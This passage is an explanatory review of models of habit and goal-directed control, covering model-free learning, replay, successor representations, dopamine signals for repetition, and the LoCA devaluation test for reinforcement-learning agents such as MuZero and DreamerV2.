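In simulations with one lever, the planner controlled pressing at first, and the stored values took over with more training. The planner kept control of opening the food tray, because that takes one less step of search. It also kept control of pressing when there were two actions for two different foods, because the agent had less experience of each action and the stored values never became reliable enough to take over.

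The model matched the results known in 2005 impressively well, including the overtraining effect that Adams reported and the lasting sensitivity that Colwill and Rescorla found in rats with two actions. It fits later experiments less well. Garr's rats on a sparse schedule became goal-directed with more training, the opposite of what the model predicts. The explanation of overtraining also assumes that the noise in planning stays the same. If animals planned better with practice, the stored values might never come to control behavior.

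Daw and colleagues also predicted that unexpected changes in a task should return control to the planner, because they leave less relevant experience to learn from. This resembles Bouton's finding that surprising food can turn a habit back into a goal-directed action. But in one of Bouton's experiments, the surprise was a meal in the home cage, and the task had not changed.

### Is planning worth the time?

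Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, point out that the planner in this model never stops working. Both systems calculate a value before every choice, so an overtrained animal should take as long to decide as a beginner. Rats at a junction in a maze look back and forth between the options early in training, and do this much less once they know the maze well. Keramati and colleagues therefore proposed that an animal plans only if the expected benefit is greater than the cost of the delay:

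value of perfect information > *R̄* × τ

The left side is how much the animal can expect to gain from knowing an action's exact value, which is high only if the knowledge might change its choice. On the right, *R̄* is the average reward per second the animal has recently earned, and τ (tau) is the time planning takes. If an animal earns 0.2 units of reward per second and planning takes half a second, planning is worthwhile only if it improves the choice by more than 0.1 units.

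The researchers simulated agents that pressed for a reward of 1, then changed the reward to −1 and tested them in extinction. Agents trained for 40 trials were still planning, and after devaluation they were immediately no more likely to press than to choose the alternative. Agents trained for 240 trials had stopped planning, so devaluation did not affect their choices at first. But because they earned nothing during the extinction test, *R̄* gradually fell towards zero. Planning then meant giving up almost no reward, so the agents resumed it and adjusted to the devaluation without ever receiving the −1 outcome.

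Some evidence supports this late adjustment. Balleine and Dezfouli (2019), in *Hierarchical Action Control*, cite work in which overtrained rats became more sensitive to devaluation as an extinction test went on, although they explain it differently. If this pattern is common, the length of the test could affect whether an experimenter finds a habit.

The lever and chain example would be a good way to compare the two models because its rewards are unequal. Keramati and colleagues expect habit to take over after long training, since an agent that is sure the lever is better gains nothing by thinking about it. They read Daw's model as predicting that the planner keeps control, because the agent still has two actions and two outcomes to learn about. If the pellet and the drink were equally good, both models would predict goal-directed behaviour. Keramati and colleagues knew of no experiment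 with unequal rewards.

Their model has a weakness that matters for devaluation. It assumes the planner has perfect information, and the choice to plan depends only on what the habit system has stored. In the model, an animal would therefore use its planner just as often when the planner had no useful information.

### Habits that store no values

All these models treat a habit as the product of past reward. Miller, Ludvig and colleagues note that this fits poorly with an older idea in psychology, that people form habits by repeating an action whether or not it is rewarded. In 2019 Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig published a computer model in which habits contain no values.

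The basic idea is that each situation has a habit strength *H* for each action, which the agent updates according to what it did:

new *H*(*s*, *a*) = old *H*(*s*, *a*) + η[*A* − *H*(*s*, *a*)]

*A* is 1 if the agent took action *a* and 0 otherwise. The equation has no term for reward. An agent that pressed the lever on nine trials out of ten and pulled the chain on the other would end up with a habit strength of about 0.9 for the lever and 0.1 for the chain.

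The agent then combines habit strength, *H*, with the planner's value, *Q*. In a simple version, the pull of an action is *wH* + (1 − *w*)*Q*, where *w* is the weight on habit. After the pellet is devalued to −1, the planner's value is −0.9 for the lever and 0.45 for the chain, so the agent keeps pressing the lever only if *w* is above about 0.63. Bao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-Like Agents*, use a similar formula, adapted from the 2019 model, to make simulated people behave more naturally. They give habit more weight when a character is stressed, worn out or mentally overloaded.

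In an agent of this kind, by contrast, pressing and getting the bad pellet raises the habit strength of pressing from 0.9 to 0.91, because the agent has pressed once more. The strength falls only when the agent does something else. If the planner makes it pull the chain instead, the strength of pressing drops to 0.81. Bad results can therefore break such a habit only by causing another part of the agent to select a different action.

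In the lever example, a model-free habit is based on value but survives when the animal relearns the outcome's value away from the lever. The reasoning reported in the Brown Daily Herald's *Study suggests habits formed by repetition not reward* (2019), that relearning an outcome's value should be enough to change a value-based habit, is therefore not quite right. The value-based and repetition-based accounts predict different behavior only once the action has produced the changed outcome several times.

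### A dopamine signal for repetition

Neuroscientists took model-free learning seriously partly because the activity of many dopamine cells resembles the prediction error δ. If the brain also strengthened actions just for being repeated, it would need a second signal for *A* − *H*, the difference between what the animal did and what it was expected to do. *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues, 2025) reports a signal like this in mice.

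The mice heard a burst of mostly high or mostly low tones and had to go to the left or right port, depending on the sound, to get a reward. The researchers measured dopamine in the tail of the striatum, the rear end of the structure that rats need for habits. Dopamine rose when a mouse moved toward the side opposite the recording. This response shrank as the mice learned which way to go after each sound, and grew again when the researchers replaced a familiar sound with white noise, so that the usual movement was no longer predictable. Getting a larger or smaller reward than expected did not significantly change the response, but it did change dopamine in another part of the striatum.

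Greenstreet and colleagues then triggered dopamine release in the tail of the striatum as mice made a choice in response to one kind of sound. The mice became more likely to make that choice on later trials, but not on the trial with the stimulation, so the dopamine seemed to teach them the response without directly causing the movement. The mice showed no preference for a place where they received the same stimulation, so the dopamine wasn't acting as a reward.

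Repetition alone can't teach an animal which action is right. A simulated agent with only this signal kept choosing left and right at random because it had done so before. An agent that also learned from reward mastered the task faster than one that learned from reward alone. Similarly, silencing cells in the tail had no significant effect on mice early in training, but it increasingly affected their choices once they were getting more than about 65% right.

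In the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Scientists discover new way brain learns*, lead researcher Marcus Stephenson-Jones says the group thinks it has found a mechanism responsible for habits. The experiments are good evidence that the brain can strengthen an action regardless of its reward. The evidence linking this to habits as devaluation experiments define them is less direct. It comes from earlier models, in which associations learned this way don't change when an outcome is devalued. The group also found the dopamine signal for movement in the tail of the striatum, whereas the lesion experiments with rats involved the dorsolateral striatum. Greenstreet and colleagues suspect that movement signals play the same role in the dorsolateral striatum, but they found responses to reward when they recorded from the rear of that region. The brain may use both movement and reward signals to strengthen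 habits.

Evidence from people also supports a role for repetition. In *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* (Wagner, Frölich and colleagues, 2026), 60 people pressed keys to follow targets on a screen, with 600 milliseconds for each response. In half of the blocks, the targets repeated a sequence of 12 positions. Sometimes two targets appeared at once, and participants had to choose the one more likely to earn a point, which was not always next in the sequence. The model that best explained their choices included a habit that grew with the number of repetitions, and participants held it back when it conflicted with their goal. The chances of reward never changed, so the study can't show how such a habit responds to a change in those chances.

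### Habits as sequences of actions

Amir Dezfouli and Bernard Balleine have proposed that a habit is a series of actions that the animal performs as one unit. *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control*, an editorial on this research, gives the example of a regular tea drinker, for whom putting the teabag in the pot, adding hot water and pouring the tea can merge into a single action, making tea. Once the person decides to make tea, the steps follow automatically.

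A trained rat might similarly combine approaching the lever, pressing it, going to the tray and returning to the lever. It would choose the whole sequence by planning, then carry it out without evaluating each part. Balleine and Dezfouli argue that the rat ignores outcomes within the sequence, so it should stop if the outcome of the whole sequence loses its value but carry on if the devalued food belongs to a step in the middle. They suggest that the late adjustment during extinction occurs because the sequence breaks up when it no longer brings food, leaving the rat to consider each press separately.

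This theory could explain almost any result unless there is a way to tell where a sequence begins and ends. A study from Sean Ostlund's laboratory identified sequences by checking whether rats followed a press with a visit to the food tray. Devaluation reduced pressing overall, but it had less effect on presses followed by a visit than on presses alone, so a larger share of the remaining presses for the devalued food were followed by a visit, as the theory predicts.

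Dezfouli and Balleine also found signs of sequences in a version of the two-step task where people made a second choice after reaching one of two slot machines. After a pair of choices earned a reward, people who repeated the first choice on the next try tended to repeat the second as well, even when they had landed at the other machine. They did this when they responded in under 379 milliseconds, while responses that broke the pattern took more than 437 milliseconds.

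People may have no model-free habits, since a planner choosing between action sequences can produce the same pattern of choices in the two-step task as a model-free learner. Suppose someone picks "left, then left" and wins money. If they ignore which machine they passed through, they learn only that this sequence won money, and they repeat it. A model-free learner would also repeat its first choice.

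Morris and Cushman (2019), in *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?*, separated model-free learning from the use of action sequences by replacing the simple win or loss with payoffs from −5 to 5. They argue that with so many possible payoffs, people keep track of where each one came from, and a planner choosing sequences no longer looks model-free. In two experiments, people still showed the pattern of model-free learning, along with signs of using sequences. People therefore seem to have at least two kinds of automatic behaviour, although these experiments did not include a separate devaluation test.

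### What happens when the unwanted food arrives?

An ordinary extinction test can't distinguish between these accounts of habit, because they all allow the animal to keep pressing. They make different predictions once pressing delivers the devalued food again.

| Account | In extinction | When presses deliver the devalued food |
|---|---|---|
| Planning, with the new value known | stops pressing at once | stays away from the lever |
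| Model-free habit | presses as much as a control | stored value falls with each bad pellet |
| Habit from repetition alone | keeps pressing if the habit outweighs the plan | each press strengthens the habit, unless planning overrides it |
| Action sequence | keeps pressing if the food belongs to a step inside the sequence | the planner can reject the sequence once its results count against it |

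Balleine and Dezfouli report that overtrained rats quickly cut back on pressing when it delivers food they have come to dislike, about as fast as moderately trained rats do. This is easier to explain if a planning system takes over than if a habit slowly relearns its value. Damage to the brain regions that support goal-directed action weakens this reduction in pressing, and some rats with the damage keep pressing for food they refuse to eat.

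This last result is hard to explain with the model-free account, in which the stored value should fall even without a planner. A habit built by repetition would produce this result if nothing could override it. But a rat that leaves the food uneaten may not experience a reward as low as −1. If it experiences no reward, its stored value will fall only as fast as in extinction, and a short test might miss the difference.

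### The planner's own stored estimates

The planner in the lever example switched immediately because its estimate *R̂* of the pellet's value had already changed from 1 to −1. The incentive learning experiments show that rats often have to taste a food again before their pressing reflects its new value. Until then, a planner would multiply the old estimate of 1 by 0.9 and press the lever, as the model-free learner does.

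The planner might not learn faster than the model-free learner. Suppose it also corrects *R̂* by a tenth of the error each time it tastes the pellet. Its estimate falls from 1 to 0.8, 0.62 and 0.46, which makes pressing worth 0.72, 0.56 and 0.41, the same values the model-free learner had after one, two and three bad pellets. But the planner can taste the pellets anywhere, including in its home cage, while the model-free learner has to press the lever for each one, unless it can learn again from past experience.

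Keramati and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the animal has had a chance to learn the food's new value before the test. Even when the animal hasn't had that chance, an out-of-date *R̂* doesn't explain all the results. Balleine's rats stopped opening the food flap before they began pressing the lever less, yet a planner would use the same estimate of the food's value for both actions, so it should get both wrong.

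Daw and colleagues can explain the difference. On their account, the planner is too uncertain to take control before the rat tastes the food. Opening the flap requires less looking ahead than pressing, so the planner is more certain about the flap and controls that action first. The standard view is that the rat has yet to learn the food's value. Daw and colleagues suggest testing the two accounts in rats whose habit system has been disabled. If the planner has no competition, these rats should press less without tasting the food again, whereas the standard view predicts that they would still need to taste it.

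A planner may also use stored values to shorten its search. Searching to the end of a long plan takes a lot of computation, so programs commonly search a few steps ahead and then use a stored value for whatever comes after. In the version of the example with a flap, a planner might search only as far as the pellet dropping into the tray, find a stored value of 0.9 for that situation, and rate pressing at 0.81. It could do this even if it had already learned that the pellet was disgusting, because its search would stop before using that information. Daw and colleagues cite evidence that animals store the value of signals for food in this way. Animals can learn a new response to a signal whose food has already been devalued, which suggests that the signal has kept some of its old value.

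## Can stored values be revised without repeating the original experience?

An agent can revise an action's stored value without repeating the action, by replaying it from memory. It can also store its predictions in a form that needs no revision when a reward changes. An agent that uses either method could pass the devaluation test that the model-free learner in the lever example failed, even if it does no planning when it chooses.

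### Learning from imagined presses

The computer scientist Richard Sutton introduced the best-known replay method, Dyna, in 1990. A Dyna agent uses stored values to choose actions, like a model-free learner, but it also learns a model of what each action leads to and how good the result is. When it has time to spare, it picks an action it has taken before, uses the model to predict the result, and updates that action's stored value as if it had just taken the action.

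In the lever example, suppose the agent has tasted the bad pellet in its home cage, so its model now gives the pellet a value of −1. Replaying three presses while the lever is out of reach then lowers the lever's stored value from 0.9 to 0.41, the same drop that three real presses with bad pellets caused. When the lever returns, the agent pulls the chain instead because the chain is still worth 0.45.

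The simulated press has to use the pellet's new worth to change the stored value. If the agent replays a record of an old press with its original reward of 1, the prediction error is 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 and the stored value stays the same. This is a problem for artificial agents that learn from stored records.

The order of replay matters too. If the agent has to press the lever and then open a flap, replaying the press first has no effect, because the flap still has its old value. Replaying the flap first lowers its value to 0.72, and replaying the press then lowers the lever's value from 0.81 to 0.79. In *Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning*, Momennejad, Otto and colleagues (2018) describe prioritised sweeping, a standard way to choose the order. After a surprise, the agent prioritises replaying the steps that could have led to it.

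Stored values can become as accurate as a planner's with enough replay, but *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* points out that an agent with too little replay behaves like an ordinary model-free learner.

Replay makes the habits of overtrained rats harder to explain. Recordings from the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory and navigation, show that rats replay familiar routes while they rest and sleep. Devaluation usually takes several sessions, so rats have plenty of time for replay. If replaying a few lever presses were enough to update their value, an overtrained rat should press less when the lever returns. Perhaps rats rarely replay lever presses, or replay them with the reward's old value. Alternatively, habits may contain no values for replay to correct, as in the model by Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig.

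### Do people revise their choices while they rest?

Gershman, Markman and Otto, in *Retrospective Revaluation in Sequential Decision Making* (2014), used a four-part game to look for signs of replay in people. Players first learned that picture A led to a green screen and picture B to a blue one. In the second part they chose between A and B for money, without going on to the next screen. A paid two cents and B paid one, so nearly everyone came to prefer A. In the third part they started on the coloured screens, where the best choice paid two cents on green and 25 cents on blue. Finally, they chose between A and B ten more times without seeing what they earned.

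These last choices again ended before the next screen, so A was still worth more than B. A planner that looked ahead only to the point where the choices ended would stay with A, and a model-free learner would too, because it had never received the blue screen's money after choosing B. A Dyna agent would come to prefer B, because replaying B during the third part would add the value of the blue screen to B's stored value.

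Some players also had to count high-pitched tones during the third part, which the researchers expected to interfere with replay. The table gives the share of choices that went to B.

| Experiment | Third part of the game | B before | B after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (119 people) | 30 choices | 12% | 56% |
| 1 | 30 choices while counting tones | 11% | 41% |
| 2 (172 people) | 30 choices | 12% | 53% |
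| 2 | 30 choices while counting tones | 13% | 33% |
| 2 | 50 choices | 11% | 45% |
| 2 | 50 choices while counting tones | 10% | 54% |
| 3 (106 people) | 30 choices while counting tones | 12% | 40% |
| 3 | the same, then three minutes' rest | 11% | 54% |

Counting tones reduced the switch to B, but 20 extra choices made up for it. Three minutes of sitting quietly and listening to Prokofiev also made up for it, although this gave players no new information about the game. This result most resembles replay, but it is only just statistically significant. The paper also reports 117 degrees of freedom for the comparison, which is impossible with 106 people, so one of those numbers must be wrong.

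A simpler explanation is that players misunderstood the last part and planned two steps ahead, since the opening instructions had told them to take the next screen into account. In a fourth experiment, the researchers told 92 people that their earnings would not depend on second-stage choices, but these players still chose B almost half the time. Counting tones disrupts planning in other tasks, but doing it during the final choices made no difference here. That counts against planning at the last moment, though Gershman and colleagues accept that other kinds of model could produce the same results.

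Momennejad and colleagues looked for replay directly in brain scans of 24 people. The participants played a thief who searched buildings in four cities for money. In each city they learned which first move led to the best-paying room, then practised only in the later rooms, with three 30-second rests. In two cities the payments in those rooms changed so that the other first move became better. The participants then returned to the start and made four choices without seeing the results.

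The researchers could detect signs of replay in the brain scans because the starting point and the later rooms were marked by different kinds of picture. For example, if a face marked the start and scenes marked the rooms, face-related brain activity during a rest suggested that the person was thinking about the start, which they had not seen since the first part of the game. The researchers ignored the first ten seconds of each rest to exclude activity left over from the task.

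People with more of this activity were more likely to switch to the better first move. The correlation was 0.54 in the cities where payments had changed, though with 24 people the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.8. In the other cities it was −0.13. Activity related to the later rooms did not predict switching, so the result probably doesn't just reflect how attentive people were. When the researchers analyzed cities with steady payments separately from those where payments varied at random, they found a significant correlation only where payments varied.

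The scans also could not show which face a person had in mind, or whether they went through the steps in order. Because the researchers did not control how much people replayed, the study can't show that replay caused the switch. Gershman and colleagues did control the opportunity for replay in their rest experiment, but had no way to observe whether replay occurred. Together, the two studies make a better case for replay than either does alone.

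Replay may also change stored values without changing what people do. In *Model-based learning retrospectively updates model-free values*, people's ratings of how good different options were showed signs of updating that their choices did not. They may have worked out after each result what they should have done. Choices in the two-step task look the same whether people do this or plan ahead, so some people who seem to plan may be revising values afterwards.

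### Storing where actions lead

A stored value such as 0.9 for the lever combines how reliably and how soon pressing brings a pellet with how good the pellet is. Once the two are mixed, the agent can't replace one and keep the other. In 1993 Peter Dayan proposed storing them separately, in what he called the successor representation. For each action, the agent stores how much it expects to visit each later situation, giving less weight to visits further in the future:

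*M*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) = expected sum of γ^*t* over every future step *t* at which the agent is in *s*′

It also keeps an estimate *R̂*(*s*′) of the reward in each situation. To find the value of an action, it multiplies the two and adds up the results:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = Σ *M*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) × *R̂*(*s*′)

In the lever example, pressing leads to the pellet one step later, so the lever's stored predictions are 0.9 for the pellet and 0 for the drink. The chain's are 0 for the pellet and 0.9 for the drink. The values are therefore 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for the lever and 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 for the chain, as before. When the pellet's worth falls to −1, the lever's value becomes 0.9 × −1 = −0.9. The agent pulls the chain at its next choice without pressing the lever again, replaying a press or searching through possible futures.

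The change reaches actions further from the pellet just as quickly. If the agent has to press and then open a flap, its stored predictions of the pellet are 0.81 for pressing and 0.9 for opening the flap. Once *R̂* is −1, the values of these actions are −0.81 and −0.9. After eating three bad pellets, the model-free learner had only lowered its values to 0.76 for pressing and 0.41 for opening the flap.

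The same is true of a world of any size. Let **r** be the list of rewards in every situation, and **T** the table of probabilities that the agent, following its current policy, moves from each situation to each other one. The values of all situations are then

values = γ**Tr** + γ²**T**²**r** + γ³**T**³**r** + … = (γ**T** + γ²**T**² + γ³**T**³ + …)**r** = **Mr**

*Reward Bases* gives this derivation but starts discounting one step later. The part in brackets is the successor representation, defined here for situations instead of actions. It contains no rewards, so changing **r** does not change it, and multiplying it once by the new **r** gives all the new values.

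The agent can learn these predictions without a model of the world. It uses the same kind of error correction as the model-free learner, but applies it to visits instead of rewards. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first press that brings a pellet raises the pellet prediction stored for the lever from 0 to 0.09, and further presses bring it closer to 0.9.

Standard devaluation tests can't distinguish this agent from a planner. The experimenter changes only what the food is worth, and both agents respond at once. Both depend on *R̂*, so both will keep pressing if *R̂* is out of date. A rat that passes the test must know something about where pressing leads, but it may have used a stored summary instead of imagining the steps.

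### When the summary is out of date

The successor representation is fast because it assumes that the agent will keep behaving as it did during learning and that the layout of the world will stay the same. To see what happens when either assumption fails, suppose that pressing the lever now opens a compartment with two flaps. The left flap leads to a pellet worth 1 and the right flap to a cracker worth 0. The agent learns to open only the left flap, so its stored predictions for pressing are 0.81 for the pellet and 0 for the cracker. The chain is still worth 0.45.

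The experimenter then puts the agent straight into the compartment, where it finds one of three changes. The agent then returns to the lever and rates pressing as follows.

| Change | Planner | Successor representation | Model-free learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pellet is now worth −1 | 0, pulls the chain | −0.81, pulls the chain | 0.81, presses |
| The pellet is worth −1 and the cracker is worth 3 | 2.43, presses | −0.81, pulls the chain | 0.81, presses |
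| The left flap now leads to an empty tray | 0, pulls the chain | 0.81, presses | 0.81, presses |

In the second case, pressing is now the best choice because the agent could open the right flap. The agent's stored prediction for the cracker is zero, so making the cracker worth more can't change the value of pressing. The model-free learner chooses correctly only because its value for the lever hasn't changed. In the third case, the agent has learned that the left flap no longer leads to a pellet, but it stored the lever's prediction separately and will correct it only after pressing again.

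Replay can correct these predictions the same way it corrects stored values. After discovering the empty tray, the agent can replay a press, predict the compartment, and reduce its expectation of the pellet. Researchers call this combination of predictions and replay SR-Dyna. It handles the first of the three changes immediately and can handle the second and third with time.

### Changes in reward and changes in layout

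People who use a successor representation should adjust more easily to a changed reward than to a changed layout. Momennejad and others tested this in 2017. In their first experiment, 58 people watched sequences of pictures that ended in different rewards, and learned which starting picture was better. They then saw only the later pictures. In some games the final rewards had swapped places, and in others the middle pictures now led to each other's endings. Both changes made the other starting picture better, but people changed their preference more when the rewards had moved.

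People did adjust partly to the new layout, which a pure successor representation would not allow, so the team concluded that people combine it with planning or replay. But a planner that learned layouts more slowly than rewards could also explain the difference. The second experiment therefore added a change like the cracker's, in which a large reward appeared somewhere people had little reason to go before. Only a reward had changed, so a planner should have adjusted easily, but people found it about as hard as a change in layout, as the successor representation predicts.

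That second result did not hold up in a larger study. Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues (2026), in *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts*, extended the task to ten locations in a virtual apartment or bar and tested 520 people online, half of them high-risk drinkers. People again adjusted much better to changed rewards than to a changed layout, with about 25 times the odds of switching to the new best path. But they adjusted just as well when the new reward was somewhere they had rarely gone, which the standard successor representation can't explain.

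Musial and colleagues think the explanation is how the game began. Players had to try each of the four paths once, so they may have stored predictions that treated all paths as equally likely. An agent that had opened both flaps equally often would predict 0.405 for the pellet and 0.405 for the cracker. After the second change in the table, it would value pressing the lever at 0.405 × (−1 + 3) = 0.81 and correctly prefer it to pulling the chain. But during training it would have valued pressing at only 0.405, and so pulled the chain when the lever was better.

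The team proposed this explanation after seeing the results, which could also come from a planner that learns layouts slowly. The modified successor representation fitted people's choices somewhat better. People also responded faster after a layout change than after a reward change (about 552 milliseconds versus 599), which would be odd if they were working through a new layout. But people who hadn't learned the new layout in the only nine rounds they had would also have responded quickly. The researchers suggest giving people more rounds, which should help a slow planner but not someone relying on stored predictions.

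Setting also mattered, with both high-risk and low-risk drinkers adjusting less well to changed rewards in the virtual bar than in the apartment. Based on its models, the team attributed this to more model-free learning. Like the rats whose habits depended on the chamber, people may use different methods in different places.

### Agents that can take a new reward function

Storing a prediction for every possible situation is impractical for an artificial agent in a large world. As Carvalho and colleagues explain, successor features avoid this by describing situations with a shared set of features and predicting how much of each feature the agent will encounter. If reward is a weighted sum of the features, the value of an action is

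*Q*(*s*, *a*) = ψ(*s*, *a*) · *w*

Here ψ (psi) is the list of predicted feature totals, and *w* is the list of weights, which measure how good or bad each feature is. The dot means multiplying each total by its weight and adding the results. *Reward Bases* combines its separate values in much the same way, with the animal's needs as the weights.

Suppose a delivery robot has learned to predict how many parcels it will deliver and how many people it will disturb on each route. It expects 0.9 parcels and 2 people disturbed on a short route, and 0.8 parcels and 0.1 people disturbed on a long one. If its designers reward only parcels, the routes are worth 0.9 and 0.8, so it takes the short one. If they then give disturbing people a weight of −0.2, the short route is worth 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 and the long one 0.8 − 0.02 = 0.78. The robot switches to the long route immediately, without retraining,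 because its designers have supplied the new reward function as weights it can apply to its stored predictions.

The designers can only reward or penalise what the features describe. If the robot has no feature for noise, no choice of weights will make it quieter. Carvalho and colleagues note that successor features usually need a separate method for learning which features to use, so someone has to decide what might matter before knowing the later reward functions.

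The robot's predictions also assume its old policy. Generalised policy improvement partly fixes this by storing predictions for several policies. Given new weights, the robot works out what each action would be worth if it then followed each of those policies, and takes the action with the highest value. If its predictions are accurate, it does at least as well as it would by following any one of the stored policies. But if none of those policies ever takes it to a charging station, a large new reward for going there may have no effect, just like the reward for the cracker.

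An agent that has to discover the new rewards itself faces a further delay. In *Temporally Extended Successor Representations*, Sargent, Barry and colleagues (2022) trained agents in three small grid worlds for 10,000 episodes, then moved the reward to another location without signaling the change. Agents with a successor representation adapted their policies in far fewer episodes than model-free agents, which kept heading for the old location. The fastest agent could also choose to repeat an action up to seven times in a row. In the hardest world, it adapted about 3.5 times as fast as the next best agent.

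Sargent and colleagues suggest that repeating actions helped because it carried the agent further from its old route, making it more likely to come across the reward. In the same world, agents that had not learned when to repeat actions did not, on average, find the best route even in 10,000 episodes. If designers wrote the reward's new location directly into the agent's reward estimates, the agent would not have to search for it, but would still need useful predictions about how to get there.

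## Do artificial agents adjust when their reward function changes?

Artificial agents that plan with a learned model of the world often keep pursuing a goal after its reward has fallen, even though planning should make it easy to adjust. In *The LoCA Regret*, Van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020) introduced a test for this called Local Change Adaptation (LoCA), which they based on experiments with animals and people.

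### A devaluation test for machines

The agent moves around a simulated world with two goals, T1 and T2, at opposite ends. Reaching T1 earns a reward of 4, reaching T2 earns 2, and there are no other rewards. The researchers use a discount factor close to 1, so distance matters little and a trained agent heads for T1 from almost everywhere. With a discount factor of 0.97, if the agent is 12 steps from each goal, T1 is worth 4 × 0.97¹² = 2.78 and T2 is worth 1.39. Even when the agent is two steps from T2 and 22 steps from T1, going to T1 is worth more (2.05 against 1.88).

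The researchers then cut the reward at T1 to 1 and place the agent right beside it, behind a one-way passage. The agent repeatedly collects the smaller reward but can't leave to approach T1 from anywhere else. This is like letting a rat eat the spoiled food from the tray while the lever is out of reach. Finally, the researchers switch learning off, start the agent midway between the goals, and see where it goes. The agent can't correct itself along the way, much as a rat in an extinction test gets no new pellets to learn from.

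T2 is now the better goal from everywhere outside the passage. A planner that has learned the new reward should head for T2 at once. A model-free agent has lowered its stored values only for situations close to T1, so from the middle it should still head for T1.

In the original version of the test, the agent then trains in the whole world, with regular pauses for trials. The researchers measure how much of this training it needs:

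regret = Σ (1 − *f*) × *n*

Here *f* is the fraction of trials in which the agent reaches T2 in time, and *n* is the number of training steps between one set of trials and the next. Regret would be 10,000 for an agent that always missed T2 for 10,000 steps and always reached it after that, and zero for an agent that adjusted at once.

Van Seijen's team began with a grid of 25 by 4 squares, small enough for an agent to store a separate number for every square. For comparison, they trained other agents from scratch with the new rewards. The table gives both results in thousands of steps.

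| Agent | Regret from scratch | Regret after the reward change |
|---|---|---|
| Full planner | 7.3 | 0 |
| Full planner that learns its model a tenth as fast | 78.8 | 0 |
| Planner that updates one stored value per step | 10.3 | 1.7 |
| Sarsa(λ), model-free | 30.1 | 14.9 |
| Planner with a two-step model tied to its old policy | 40.3 | 24.9 |
| Planner with a five-step model tied to its old policy | 34.5 | 34.8 |
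| Q-learning, model-free | 68.3 | 39.5 |

Q-learning is the model-free method from the lever example. Sarsa(λ) is also model-free, but it passes each reward back through recent steps, so it relearns faster than Q-learning. The slow planner took longer than Q-learning to learn the task from scratch, yet it adjusted perfectly to the new reward. So how fast an agent learns a single task is a poor guide to how well it will adjust.

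The five-step planner's world model did not help it, because the model predicted where the agent would be five steps later if it behaved as usual, which meant heading for T1. The successor representation has the same weakness because its predictions also assume the old policy.

The researchers then tested MuZero, a 2019 DeepMind program that plans with a learned model and had set records on Atari video games. They used Mountain Car, a standard task in which a car with a weak engine has to climb a hill. T1 was the top of the hill, and T2 was the bottom of the valley at almost zero speed. MuZero's best regret was 2.24 thousand steps, compared with 7.30 thousand for Sarsa(λ), a model-free agent, and its other settings gave results between 2.46 and 6.12 thousand. Even its best result was well above a full planner's regret of zero, though the task is far simpler than most Atari games. Doubling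 the number of futures MuZero simulated before each move made little difference, so the problem was probably not a lack of planning time.

### Why planners fail

Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues made the test stricter in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022). They pointed out that almost any agent will adjust once it trains in the whole world again, and that good exploration can speed this up as much as good planning. In their version, an agent passes if it does nearly as well as possible from every starting point while it is still training only beside T1, and otherwise it fails.

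PlaNet and DreamerV2 are agents that learn from images. PlaNet searches through predicted futures each time it acts, while DreamerV2 trains its policy on imagined experience, much as Dyna does. In one test, each agent controlled a simulated arm with two joints and earned reward for holding the arm's tip on a target. Both learned to hold the tip on one target, T1, but neither switched to the other, T2, after the reward changed.

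Wan's team identified four causes of failure. One is that a planner may rely on stored values and update them only for the situation it is in. The team compared two planners on the grid that differed only in which square's value they updated at each step. The planner that updated a random square passed, because the effect of the changed reward at T1 gradually spread to the values of squares it was no longer visiting. The planner that updated only its current square failed, although a planner of this kind had a regret of just 1.7 thousand in the original test. In that test it could correct its values as it moved around the world, but in the new version it was stuck beside T1.

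The failed planner earned less than the model-free agent, Sarsa(λ), which still went to T1 and collected its reward of 1. The planner mostly moved back and forth and earned nothing, probably because it had learned that the squares beside T1 now had low values, while the squares just outside those still had their old high values. Wan's team thinks MuZero has a similar problem because it updates its value estimates only for situations it visits.

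A model tied to the old policy can also keep an agent from adjusting, as it did for the two-step and five-step planners. When an agent has trained long enough under the old rewards, its model predicts what happens when it heads for T1. Training beside T1 corrects the model there but leaves its predictions elsewhere unchanged.

PlaNet and DreamerV2 failed because of how they store and reuse past experience. Like many artificial agents, they keep a large store of it, called a replay buffer, and train on random samples from it. After the reward at T1 falls, the buffer still holds many records of T1 paying 4. A neural network trained on both old and new records will predict something close to their average. If there are equal numbers of each, the average is (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5, which still makes T1 look better than T2. The prediction drops below T2's reward of 2 only when new records of T1 outnumber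 old ones by more than two to one. DreamerV2 did overestimate the reward at T1 in this way.

To fix this, the researchers also tried clearing the store of old records when the reward changed. DreamerV2 then predicted the reward at T1 correctly, but its predictions for the rest of the world became badly wrong. This is catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses what it learned earlier because new training alters the same connections. The agent was seeing only the area around T1, and without old records to train on, it no longer predicted the reward of 2 at T2.

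A large store therefore keeps records of the wrong reward for T1, while a small one loses records of the right reward for T2. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) reports a later experiment on a small grid, in which agents with large stores briefly did well after the change. They did so because new records of T1 outnumbered the old ones while some records of T2 remained. Performance then fell as the store filled with experience from beside T1, so a test run only during the brief success would have wrongly suggested that the agents had adjusted.

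An agent can in principle overcome these problems. Wan's team modified an older form of Dyna to replay situations it had visited, and this agent passed the test on Mountain Car. It used a simple linear model in which learning about one situation hardly affected predictions for others. When the researchers replaced the linear model with neural networks, the agent failed again because of its memory.

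### Two repairs

Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues changed which records the agent discards. When an ordinary store of experience is full, it drops its oldest record, wherever that record came from. Theirs drops the oldest record from the same neighbourhood as the new one, so new experience of T1 replaces old experience of T1 and the records of T2 stay.

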